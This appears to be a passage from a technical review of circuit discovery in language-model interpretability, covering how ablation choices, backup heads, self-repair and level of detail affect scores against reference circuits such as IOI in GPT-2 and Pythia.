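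The three-edge circuit also shows how little the accuracy criterion requires. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. In the full model, this head is one of the negative heads, which lower the right name's logit. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no input, so it should attend equally to every position. If it still lowers the logits of the names it reads, it lowers the logit for "John" more than the one for "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. The circuit would then give the right answer by a shortcut that differs from the head's normal role.

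### Stricter criteria leave fewer candidates

To see why the criterion matters, suppose ten components each add 1 to the logit difference, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is above 0.

| What a circuit has to achieve | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 1,023 |
| At least 85% of the model's logit difference | 11 |
| Exactly the model's logit difference | 1 |

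Chen and colleagues prove a more general version of the first result. If contributions add up approximately and the model has some margin, many different sets of edges give the same answers. In the proof, they ignore normalisation and assume that the network behaves almost linearly on the task.

In an experiment by Yavuz, alternative circuits were more common when the model was less confident. The experiment used two-step questions, such as one with Simba as the intermediate step and the Lion King villain Scar as the answer. In 28 cases across three small language models, patching 12 neurons with activations from a question about the first step made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Two separate subsets of the 12 neurons could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 less confident cases, but in only 4 of the 13 more confident ones. Yavuz chose the dividing line between the groups after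 looking at some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

Matching the whole output distribution also makes circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, a method that learns which edges to keep, from different random starting points. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.064 when the objective used only the IOI answer, and 0.340 when it used KL divergence from the full model. They attribute the increase to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. But someone who wants to explain the model's computation could equally regard the answer-only circuits as incomplete.

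Even a criterion as strict as an exact match may leave several candidate circuits, because components can cancel out. Repeated searches in larger models also return different circuits that seem interchangeable, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found for Pythia models.

Some of the variety may come from the task rather than the network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared circuits for variants of the same task, and each circuit remained faithful on the other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. If a model handles the variants differently, each variant may need its own reference circuit.

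### How far training and a stated ablation help

Chen and colleagues criticise Tracr-based tests and InterpBench for assuming that each task has a single correct circuit. The best reply is that InterpBench's training penalises any influence from nodes outside the intended circuit, so a rival circuit that relied on those nodes should have disappeared. Stating which ablation is used then removes the ambiguity that affected xproportion.

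The InterpBench models partly support this. Gupta and colleagues trained them with resample ablation, then tested them with mean and zero ablation. Only nodes in the intended circuit affected the output under mean ablation, but other nodes also did under zero ablation. The researchers accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that zero ablation is widely regarded as unreliable. A simpler reading is that the other nodes supply the constants that the strictness penalty allows, so they belong in a reference circuit for zero ablation but not in one for resample ablation.

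However, the training's strictness penalty swaps only one node outside the intended circuit at a time, so two outside nodes that can replace each other could both pass. The penalty also doesn't directly rule out rival circuits that connect the intended nodes with different edges. Swaps of the intended nodes constrain these edges indirectly, but how tightly is an empirical question.

Stating the ablation is not enough to identify a single correct circuit in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with a fixed threshold and changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer.

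| Ablation | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |

With resample ablation, about half of an average circuit appeared in every run, compared with 14% for zero ablation, so neither method gave a single circuit. Some of the disagreement between runs may come from the search, because ACDC never reconsiders an edge it has dropped. The circuits also may not all be equally good, since their average accuracy was only about 91% with resample ablation and 88% with zero ablation.

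A reference circuit also needs a rule for which edges belong to it. One rule is to include every edge that changes the output by more than a set amount when corrupted alone. For a given set of prompts and a given ablation, this rule gives exactly one set of edges, although it can miss edges that compensate for each other when one is corrupted. If the reference is instead the smallest circuit that preserves the behaviour, several circuits may tie for smallest, and a score should not treat any one of them as the only right answer.

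### What would settle the question

Researchers could make references much more useful by publishing them with the six choices, the corrupted prompts and the criterion for membership. This would have prevented the mismatch in the Tracr comparison. They could also publish the circuits that meet the criterion. In small networks they could list every one, and in larger ones they could search repeatedly with a penalty for overlap.

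An edge would then be required if every qualifying circuit contains it, wrong if none does, and optional otherwise. A method should lose points for missing a required edge or adding a wrong one. Optional edges can't be scored individually, so the method's circuit would also have to pass the behavioural test as a whole. For the twenty IOI circuits in GPT-2, only 11 edges would be required and more than 7,000 would be optional, so the structural part of the score would not be very informative. In a compiled network with no spare paths, nearly every edge should be either required or wrong.

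Méloux and colleagues point out that having several valid explanations may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. A behavioural or causal test is enough for that purpose, and overlap with one particular reference is irrelevant. Structural scores matter to someone who wants to know which parts the network actually uses.

The most informative next experiment would be to run Chen and colleagues' search on InterpBench models, using resample ablation and a criterion that compares the full output. If the search repeatedly found the intended circuit, with differences only in edges that have no effect, edge scores on InterpBench would be well justified. If it found a different circuit that passed the same tests, researchers could examine whether training had left a second mechanism in place or the circuit had passed by using a shortcut.

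## Redundancy, backup heads and self-repair

Several circuits can pass the same test because networks often have more than one way to do the same thing. Structural and causal scores can conflict for such a network, and researchers disagree about whether the backup components belong in its reference circuit.

### A toy model with a spare head

Take a network with three working heads, a, b and n. Each outputs 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the score for the right answer is

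$$2\min(1,\,a+b)-0.5\,n.$$

Either a or b alone raises the score by 2, and having both raises it no further. Head n lowers the score, like the negative heads in the IOI circuit. The network scores 1.5 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one.

The circuit {a, n} also scores 1.5, so its faithfulness is 1 even though it lacks b. Its recall against the full reference {a, b, n} is 2/3. The circuit {a, b} has the same recall, but its faithfulness is 1.33 because it lacks n. Completeness compares the circuit and the model after removing the same components from both, and it shows that {a, n} is missing something. When a is removed, the model still scores 1.5, but the circuit scores −0.5.

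A method that ablates one head at a time would not find a or b in the first place. Removing either has an effect of 0, and removing n changes the score by 0.5. Suppose the network also has seven idle heads. If the method ranks heads by the size of their effect, n comes first and a and b tie with the idle heads. Of the 21 pairs of a true and an idle head, 7 are wins and 14 are ties, so the AUROC is (7 + 7)/21, or 0.67. If the method ranks heads by how much they help the right answer, n comes last and the AUROC falls to 0.33. (In MIB, exact patching also scored below chance, but nobody has established why.)

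Integrated gradients avoid the problem here. As all heads rise together from 0 to 1, the sum a + b reaches 1 at the halfway point. The gradient for a is 2 before that point and 0 after it, so the average is 1. Head b also gets 1, and n gets −0.5. All three rank above the idle heads by absolute value, so the AUROC is 1. Plain attribution patching does no better than ablation, because the gradient at the clean input is 0 for a and b.

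Another solution is to start from the corrupted run and restore one head at a time. Restoring either a or b alone raises the score from 0 to 2, and restoring n alone lowers it to −0.5, so this method also finds all three heads.

### OR, AND and ADDER gates

Heads a and b form an OR gate, since either one is enough. In an AND gate, the network needs both, as in the earlier example where "Prize" follows only if "Nobel" and "Peace" are both present. In an ADDER gate, each head contributes independently. The table compares the three gates when only the first term of the score changes.

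| | OR: 2 min(1, a + b) | AND: 2 max(0, a + b − 1) | ADDER: a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating a in a clean run | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of restoring a in a corrupted run | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradient of a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Damage from ablating both a and b | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Joint damage minus the two separate effects | 2 | −2 | 0 |

With an AND gate, ablation finds a and b, but restoration misses them. Integrated gradients find both heads in every case but don't show how they combine. The last row does show this, since it is positive when the heads are redundant, negative when they need each other and zero when they are independent.

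No list of separate head or edge scores can contain this information. Tan and colleagues derive a formula that uses the curvature of the score at the clean input to calculate the interaction between two edges that enter the same component. They conclude that the relevance of a path does not always split into independent edge scores. But their formula holds only for small changes. In the toy OR gate, the score is flat around the clean input, so the formula would give an interaction of 0 and fail to detect the gate.

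In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues classify real edges by running each discovery method twice, once with ablation and once with restoration. They assign edges found only with ablation to AND gates, edges found only with restoration to OR gates, and edges found in both runs to ADDER gates. They also built a one-layer, two-head transformer to check what existing methods recover. With ablation, EAP found neither head of an OR gate, while ACDC and Edge Pruning found one.

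The head ACDC finds depends on its search order. If it tests a first, removing a changes nothing, so ACDC drops it. Removing b then destroys the answer, so ACDC keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. This arbitrary choice accounts for some of the disagreement between repeated searches. In GPT-2 small on IOI, combining ablation and restoration reduced the average difference between 1,000-edge circuits from different random seeds by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning and 22 for ACDC.

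Chen and colleagues also show that the smallest faithful circuit needs only one edge from each OR gate, so a circuit can pass a faithfulness test without the others. If completeness means that the task fails once the circuit is removed from the model, the smallest complete circuit needs only one edge from each AND gate. In the toy AND gate, removing a alone destroys the answer, so {a, n} would pass this completeness test without b.

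To check the sorting, the researchers removed one or two edges entering the same component. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this largely follows from how they defined the group, so the other results are better evidence. Removing a second AND edge added little to the damage from the first, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, and AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

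The sorting depends on the sizes of the two circuits. If the ablation circuit is much larger, it will contain ADDER edges that the restoration circuit is too small to include, and these will look like AND edges. Chen and colleagues therefore gave both circuits about the same number of edges. They acknowledge that the scheme cannot represent other gates, such as XOR.

### Backup name movers and the Hydra effect

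Researchers first found this kind of redundancy in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for heads that directly affected the output after the knockout, and called the eight strongest ones "backup name movers".

When the name movers are intact, four of these eight heads closely resemble them, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mainly copies the first mention of the subject, and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that still work without them.

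*The Hydra Effect* showed that self-repair does not require dropout, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without it. On 1,209 prompts about facts, ablating one attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, they together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

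The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit, and the total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. The researchers conjecture that gradient descent may occasionally break a component by accident during training, and that the network learns to compensate, as it would under dropout.

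### What causes self-repair

The general term for this compensation is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual heads as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where the first term is the change in the correct word's logit after ablation and the second is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

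The experiment used a million tokens of ordinary text in Pythia-1B, and also covered other model families. Self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Ablating a useful head sometimes raised the logit. For some heads with large direct effects, the direct effect barely predicted the damage from ablation.

Part of the effect does not involve any backup. Before the final logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. If the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing else responds, then

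$$\Delta\text{logit}=\Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and $S/S'$ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, $S/S'$ was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation and in all cases with zero ablation.

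Self-repair can also come from components that normally oppose the ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of such neurons often account for much of the repair, though the neurons differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

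The negative heads in the IOI circuit work in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head 7 of layer 10 attends to earlier occurrences of words that the model is already predicting, and lowers those words' logits. Removing the name movers weakens the prediction of the indirect object, so the two negative heads suppress it less. This weaker suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later heads.

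In the toy model, this would mean that n is active only if a or b is. Ablating a and b together would then also switch off n, and the score would fall from 1.5 to 0 instead of to −0.5. The drop would be a quarter smaller than expected, even though no head had taken over the task.

When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend more to that name and lower its logit, while backup heads attend less to it and so copy it less. McDougall and colleagues also removed the direction that encodes the indirect object's logit from the signal that reaches these heads. This made little difference to most backup heads, so those heads must respond mainly to something else.

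*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found another difference between the two types in Pythia-410M. Removing ten retrieval heads one at a time gradually increased the backup response and reduced copy suppression almost to zero. Removing only the direct input from the retrieval heads did not activate the backup heads, but it did make the copy-suppression heads contribute more. The backup heads therefore seem to respond to a signal that passes through other components, so patching the direct edge from a main head to its backup could miss the connection.

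### How dormant the backups are

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair comes from components that are already responding in the intact model, rather than from backups that do nothing until another part fails. They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these neurons gradually instead of removing it.

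On their scale, a dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the clean value, −1 is the value for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later component $r$ was roughly a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component contributes more to the right answer as the main signal weakens. A true backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a jump. Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two other doses, with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

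A component that responds linearly to the main signal can still look like a dormant backup. If $E_r(\lambda)=0.5-0.5\lambda$, the component contributes 0 on the clean input, 0.5 at the midpoint and 1 when the signal is reversed. It responds to the signal throughout, but its two terms cancel on the clean input. Zero, mean and resample ablation change the main signal by different amounts, so they will show different amounts of self-repair in the same component.

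Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads of the IOI circuit, and seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. This makes a gradual response more plausible for IOI, but three heads did not clearly fit. The larger experiment used a single task and only components whose weights relate to words for truth or falsity, so it doesn't establish that every backup works this way.

Related behaviour occurs without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer on average partly reversed the output of the layer before it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they strengthened one layer's output, the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer in such a model should therefore also reduce the next layer's correction,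 which makes the ablated layer look less important.

They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, the source of most manual reference circuits. GPT-2 has other kinds of self-repair, such as backup heads, but results from it may be a poor guide to how much adjacent layers compensate in newer models.

### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

A fully dormant backup is harder to find than b in the original toy model. Suppose instead that b always outputs 0 on the corrupted input, and on the clean input outputs 0 while a works and 1 when a is gone. Ablating b, restoring it, and multiplying its change in activation by any gradient all give exactly 0, so even integrated gradients cannot distinguish b from an idle head. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that any score based only on measurements of individual components in the intact network can fail in this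 way.

Their method needs a list of main heads to remove. It measures the effect of ablating every remaining head before and after this removal, and ranks those heads by how much the effect grows. In the toy model, removing head a increases the effect of ablating head b from 0 to 2. The effect of ablating head n stays at 0.5, so n gets no credit.

Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers in GPT-2 small and tried to recover the eight published backups from the other 141 heads.

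| Score | Main heads present or removed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one head | present | 0.60 |
| EAP-IG | present | 0.58 |
| AtP*, a corrected gradient method | present | 0.67 |
| Effect of ablating one head | removed | 0.76 |
| Growth in that effect | both | 0.94 |

EAP-IG does little better than chance, unlike integrated gradients in the original toy model, where the spare head was fully active. The growth score also has a higher average precision than AtP* (0.56 against 0.10). When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depends on removing the right heads.

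The reference list favors this method. Wang and colleagues chose the backup heads by their direct effect after removing the same three name movers, so any method that repeats this removal is close to the original definition. A score based on the change in direct effect reached an AUROC of 0.97, which mainly shows that a general method can reproduce the list without knowing which two names to compare.

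A test that does not rely on the published list of backup heads is more informative. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held other heads at their normal outputs to stop them compensating. Holding the published backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Holding the eight heads with the highest growth scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for random groups of eight. The published list may therefore not be the best guide to which heads do the repair.

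The higher-scoring heads also made the circuit more complete. Gong and colleagues compared how much the model and the circuit each lose when the name movers are removed. The two losses differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, 0.30 for the published circuit and 0.24 for a circuit with the eight new heads. But the method is less convincing outside this example. Across 12 tests on four mechanisms, the growth score agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

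### Whether spare parts belong in the reference

Including backup heads in the reference circuit, or leaving them out, has a large effect on structural scores. Eight of the 26 heads in the published IOI circuit are backups. If the reference includes them, a method that finds only the other 18 heads has a recall of 69%. If the reference leaves them out, a method that returns all 26 has a precision of 69%. Changing the reference can therefore reverse the ranking of two methods that agree on every head except the backups.

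The argument for leaving out dormant backups is that a circuit should explain what the network does on normal inputs, and a head that outputs nothing useful until an experimenter ablates another head is not part of that explanation. Rushing and Nanda also warn that some self-repair may be a side effect of the unnatural internal states that ablation creates. A circuit that included every part that could respond to some failure might contain much of the network.

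The case for including backup heads is that people use circuits to predict the effects of changing a model. Someone who knew only about the name movers would wrongly expect their removal to destroy IOI performance. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion tests predictions of this kind.

The IOI backups also appear to be partly active before any removal. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the backups added 0.57 to the logit difference of 2.57 before removal and 1.68 afterwards. Rushing and Nanda report that these heads also move names on other text, even with the name movers intact, and that giving the backups the name movers' usual input makes them start moving names. The backups therefore seem able to do the same job, but their own input on IOI prompts triggers it less.

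Parts that seem unimportant on one set of prompts can matter on another. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the published IOI circuit on prompts that repeat the indirect object as well as the subject. The circuit's faithfulness was 1.29 when the indirect object was repeated once and 2.59 when it was repeated twice, so it favours the right name more strongly than the model does. This happens because the circuit keeps the path that signals the repeated subject, while the test ablates the corresponding path for the repeated indirect object. New circuits for these prompts used the same heads with extra edges.

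Heads that are active together, like a and b in the original toy model, have the strongest case for inclusion. Both do the same work on every clean input, so a reference that contains only one is arbitrary. Including a dormant backup makes sense or not depending on whether the circuit is meant to explain normal behaviour or predict the effects of interventions. A reference could list main heads and backups separately, and a benchmark could report recall for each. Rushing and Nanda think that partial self-repair is usually a smaller problem for finding the main heads, because a few components matter far more than the rest. But they warn that it can move borderline components across the threshold.

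### Joint ablations that settle a case

Four runs can distinguish the main possibilities for a pair of heads, a and b. One run removes b, one removes a, one removes both, and one removes a while holding b at its value from the clean run. The table shows the scores for versions of the toy model that all score 1.5 when intact. In the last version, a contributes 3, and b subtracts 1 in response.

| Role of b | Remove b | Remove a | Remove both | Remove a, hold b |
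|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the same work as a at all times | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Starts working when a fails | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Idle | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Opposes a | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

Removing both heads shows whether b can replace a, but not whether b was already active. The last run, which removes a and holds b at its clean value, tests this. If b was doing the same work all along, holding it has no effect. If b has to respond to the loss of a, holding it prevents the repair. Intermediate results are likely, since the IOI backups are partly active before the name movers are removed.

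Normalisation can make a head look like a backup in these tests, so the experimenter should also repeat them with the scaling factors fixed at their clean values. When Gong and colleagues did this on IOI, the AUROC of their method rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Rescaling therefore does not explain why the backups became more important, and it had been obscuring the difference between them and other heads.

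A third head may also be able to substitute for a pair. If the toy model had a head c that could replace both a and b, removing a and b would still leave the score at 1.5. The experimenter would then have to keep both removed, measure the remaining heads again, and also remove the one whose effect has grown most. The search can stop when the behaviour fails, provided that removing other groups of the same size and similar overall effect leaves it intact. Otherwise the failure may only mean that the experimenter has damaged too much of the network.

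## Level of detail and credit for partial matches

A structural score can only compare parts that the recovered circuit and the reference both list. The two often describe the network at different levels of detail, so someone has to convert one of them first. Converting to the coarser level is easy, but it hides some errors.

| Finer level | Coarser level | Usual rule for moving to the coarser level | Errors that disappear |
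|---|---|---|---|
| edges | nodes | a node counts if any of its edges does | wrong connections between the right nodes |
| query, key and value inputs | heads | a connection to a head counts if any of its three inputs does | the right sender feeding the wrong input |
| edges at each token position | edges without positions | an edge counts if it appears at any position | the right edge at the wrong token |
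| features | heads and MLP blocks | a component counts if any of its features does | the wrong feature in the right component, including split and merged features |

Moving to the finer level requires guesses, like the rule that turns node scores into edge scores.

### Head promotion

InterpBench's reference circuits treat each head as a unit, so a connection to a head counts as recovered if the circuit contains any of the head's three inputs. Tan and colleagues call this rule head promotion.

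Suppose a network has an input I, two heads A and B in the first layer, a head C in the second layer and an output O. The true circuit has four edges: I feeds the value inputs of A and C, A feeds C's query, and C feeds O. A discovery method returns eight edges: I feeds the value inputs of A, B and C, A feeds C's key, B feeds all three inputs of C, and C feeds O.

| Level of comparison | Recovered | In the reference | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
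|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inputs | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| After head promotion | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Heads only | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 |

After promotion, the edge from A to C's key counts as correct, even though it describes a different mechanism. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, so a circuit that connected those heads to the keys would misrepresent how the model avoids "John". Promotion also merges the three false edges from B to C into one.

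The same rule can lower a score. If a method finds all three true inputs of one connection and adds one false edge elsewhere, its precision is 3/4 before promotion and 1/2 afterwards.

Tan and colleagues set the size of a circuit before promotion. With a budget of 12 edges, a method that selects all three inputs of four connections has four edges left after promotion. A method that selects one input of each of 12 connections still has 12, so it has more chances to include a true edge. Promotion can also shift the chance level of AUROC. With random scores, a connection to a head gets three draws and a connection to an MLP block gets one, so the head connection ranks higher three times out of four. A random ranking then scores above 0.5 if connections to heads are more common inside the reference than outside it.

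References at this level can be very coarse. Once query, key and value inputs are merged, each of the 48 InterpBench models that Tan and colleagues set aside has the same circuit as one of eight others. In InterpBench's IOI model, Gupta and colleagues matched each node of the simplified circuit to an entire layer. Training swaps that layer as a unit, so it does not determine how the layer's four heads divide the work. If only one head did anything, a method that found just that head could lose recall for omitting the other three. Gupta and colleagues suggest training future models on subspaces instead of heads, which would also provide references for testing feature methods.

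The missing detail also affects methods that learn from known circuits. Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict which edges belong to a circuit. They gave the label of a shared connection either to all three inputs (query, key and value) or only to the highest-scoring one. Labelling all three can teach the network that a key input is correct when only the query matters. For one version of the network, labelling only the highest-scoring input gave a higher AUROC in cross-validation (0.919 against 0.893) but a lower average on held-out models (0.912 against 0.924), so neither option was clearly better.

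### The price of a node

MIB counts a selected node as all of its outgoing edges. Mueller and colleagues define the size of a circuit $C$ as the weighted edge count

$$|C|=\sum_{(u,v)\in C}\frac{|N_u\cap N_C|}{|N_u|},$$

where $N_u$ is the set of dimensions in node $u$'s output and $N_C$ is the set of dimensions in the circuit. If a method selects 192 of a node's 768 dimensions, each of the node's outgoing edges counts as 0.25.

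Under this rule, early heads count for far more edges than late ones. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer $l$, counting from 0, has $2+37(11-l)$ outgoing edges: one to the MLP block of its own layer, one to the logits, and 37 to each later layer (36 head inputs and an MLP block). The count falls from 409 in the first layer to 2 in the last. The 26 heads of the published IOI circuit have about 3,600 outgoing edges, or 11% of the network. Conmy and colleagues' edge version of the same circuit has only 1,041 edges, even with its connections to MLP blocks.

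On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it selected edges and 0.36 when it selected nodes. Mueller and colleagues think node circuits probably do badly because each node adds so many edges. CMD therefore cannot distinguish a node method that chose the wrong heads from one that chose the right heads but included edges it did not need.

The weighted count also gives every dimension the same weight, whether it carries the relevant signal or is idle. It has no obvious extension to sparse autoencoders. If each latent counted as one divided by the dictionary size, doubling the dictionary would halve the weight of each latent.

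### What circuits without positions miss

Most automatic methods decide once whether to keep an edge and apply that decision at every token position. Manual circuits such as IOI often specify the positions where an edge matters. If an edge matters at only one position in a 15-token prompt, keeping it everywhere adds 14 false edges when each position is scored separately. A score that ignores position doesn't count these 14 errors.

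*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* identifies two ways that summing an edge's effects over positions can distort a ranking. Effects of +5 at one token and −5 at another cancel to 0, which can lower recall. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of five tokens also ranks above one with an effect of 3 at a single token, which can lower precision.

The researchers measured both problems with EAP scores for GPT-2 small on IOI. To test for cancellation, they compared a ranking that added signed effects over positions with one that added absolute effects. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings from different samples of prompts. They then replaced the sum of absolute effects with the largest effect at any position, and the top 1% differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between samples.

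These comparisons show that the treatment of positions matters, but not which ranking is right. If a circuit has to keep an edge at every token or at none, effects of +5 and −5 at two tokens roughly cancel. The total is misleading only if the circuit can keep the edge at one token and drop it at the other.

The proposed solution gives each token position its own edges. It also adds edges for the information that attention moves between tokens, and estimates their effects by replacing one query, key or value at a time. On Greater-Than, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as circuits without positions but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, since a circuit without positions has to include each edge at every token, which accounts for a factor of 12 on a 12-token prompt.

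Prompts of different lengths need another conversion. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* divides each prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both count as the subject. It then adds up the effects within each span, where opposite effects can still cancel. A language model chose the spans. On Greater-Than, it first put all four digits of the start year into one span, and the smaller circuits were less faithful than those from a human division. With added information about which tokens influenced GPT-2, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human division did, and the paper reports no significant difference in faithfulness between the two versions. There is no accepted standard for choosing spans, so a reference circuit built on them depends partly on how they were chosen.

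### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different edges also do different things. They kept the task fixed and changed only how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target.

The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, based on the models' training text, and matched word lengths across the bands. A fifth condition sampled from all four. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

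| Model | Jaccard overlap, same band | Jaccard overlap, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Circuits for the same word-frequency band shared slightly more edges than circuits for different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But the circuits worked almost as well on words from other bands. In Pythia-1.4B, they were right on 88% of prompts from their own band and 86% of prompts from other bands, and the gap was at most about three percentage points in any model. Someone who looked only at edges might therefore see more difference in how the models process rare and common words than the accuracy results support.

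Transfer efficiency measures whether the edges that differ between bands are specialised. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the core of edges that appeared in all five conditions, added further edges from band $b$'s circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band. If $\Delta_b$ is the gain on band $b$ and $\Delta_{b\to b'}$ is the gain on another band, then

$$\text{TE}(b)=\frac{\frac14\sum_{b'\neq b}\Delta_{b\to b'}}{\Delta_b}.$$

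A value of 1 means the added edges help all bands equally. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by at most three percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. However, in all five models the gains match the difference between the core and full circuits. This suggests that the test added every edge outside the core, including edges that several conditions share. That would make a high transfer efficiency less surprising. The whole-circuit results do not have this problem.

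Most of the edges that appeared in only one condition seem to be artifacts of the search. Between 87% and 93% of them occurred in only one of the three runs, and EAP-IG ranked them near or beyond the cut-off for a circuit of that size. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the core lacked in every model except the smallest.

The circuits were not completely interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits. They also found that swapping internal vectors between bands transferred the answer almost as reliably as swapping within a band. But the swaps were in late layers, where the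 vector may already contain the answer, so they are weak evidence of how the model found it.

The choice between nodes and edges had the largest effect. Source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any node that sends at least one selected edge, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The smallest gap was 22 points, in Pythia-70M. The incomplete core of Pythia-1.4B scored higher at source level than the full circuits did at edge level.

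These gaps apply only to the core. Whole circuits already score well at edge level in the larger models and have less room to improve. Source-level evaluation uses the same conversion as MIB, but MIB counts the extra edges toward the circuit's size. Source-level evaluation keeps them without counting them, which makes a small circuit look more accurate than its listed edges are. It is still a reasonable test when the claim is only that certain heads matter.

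To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another it had to answer from a memorised table. Seven of ten models learned both rules, and in six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLP blocks. In those six models, overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule and 58% accurate on the other, and transfer efficiency was about −0.06.

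A second experiment used subject–verb agreement and produced another 75 circuits. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99% across the three bands with matched word lengths. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically significant advantage, 1.9 percentage points, for circuits tested on their own band. The larger circuits for rarer words did not reappear, and Bayat Makou and colleagues did not repeat the source-level comparison.

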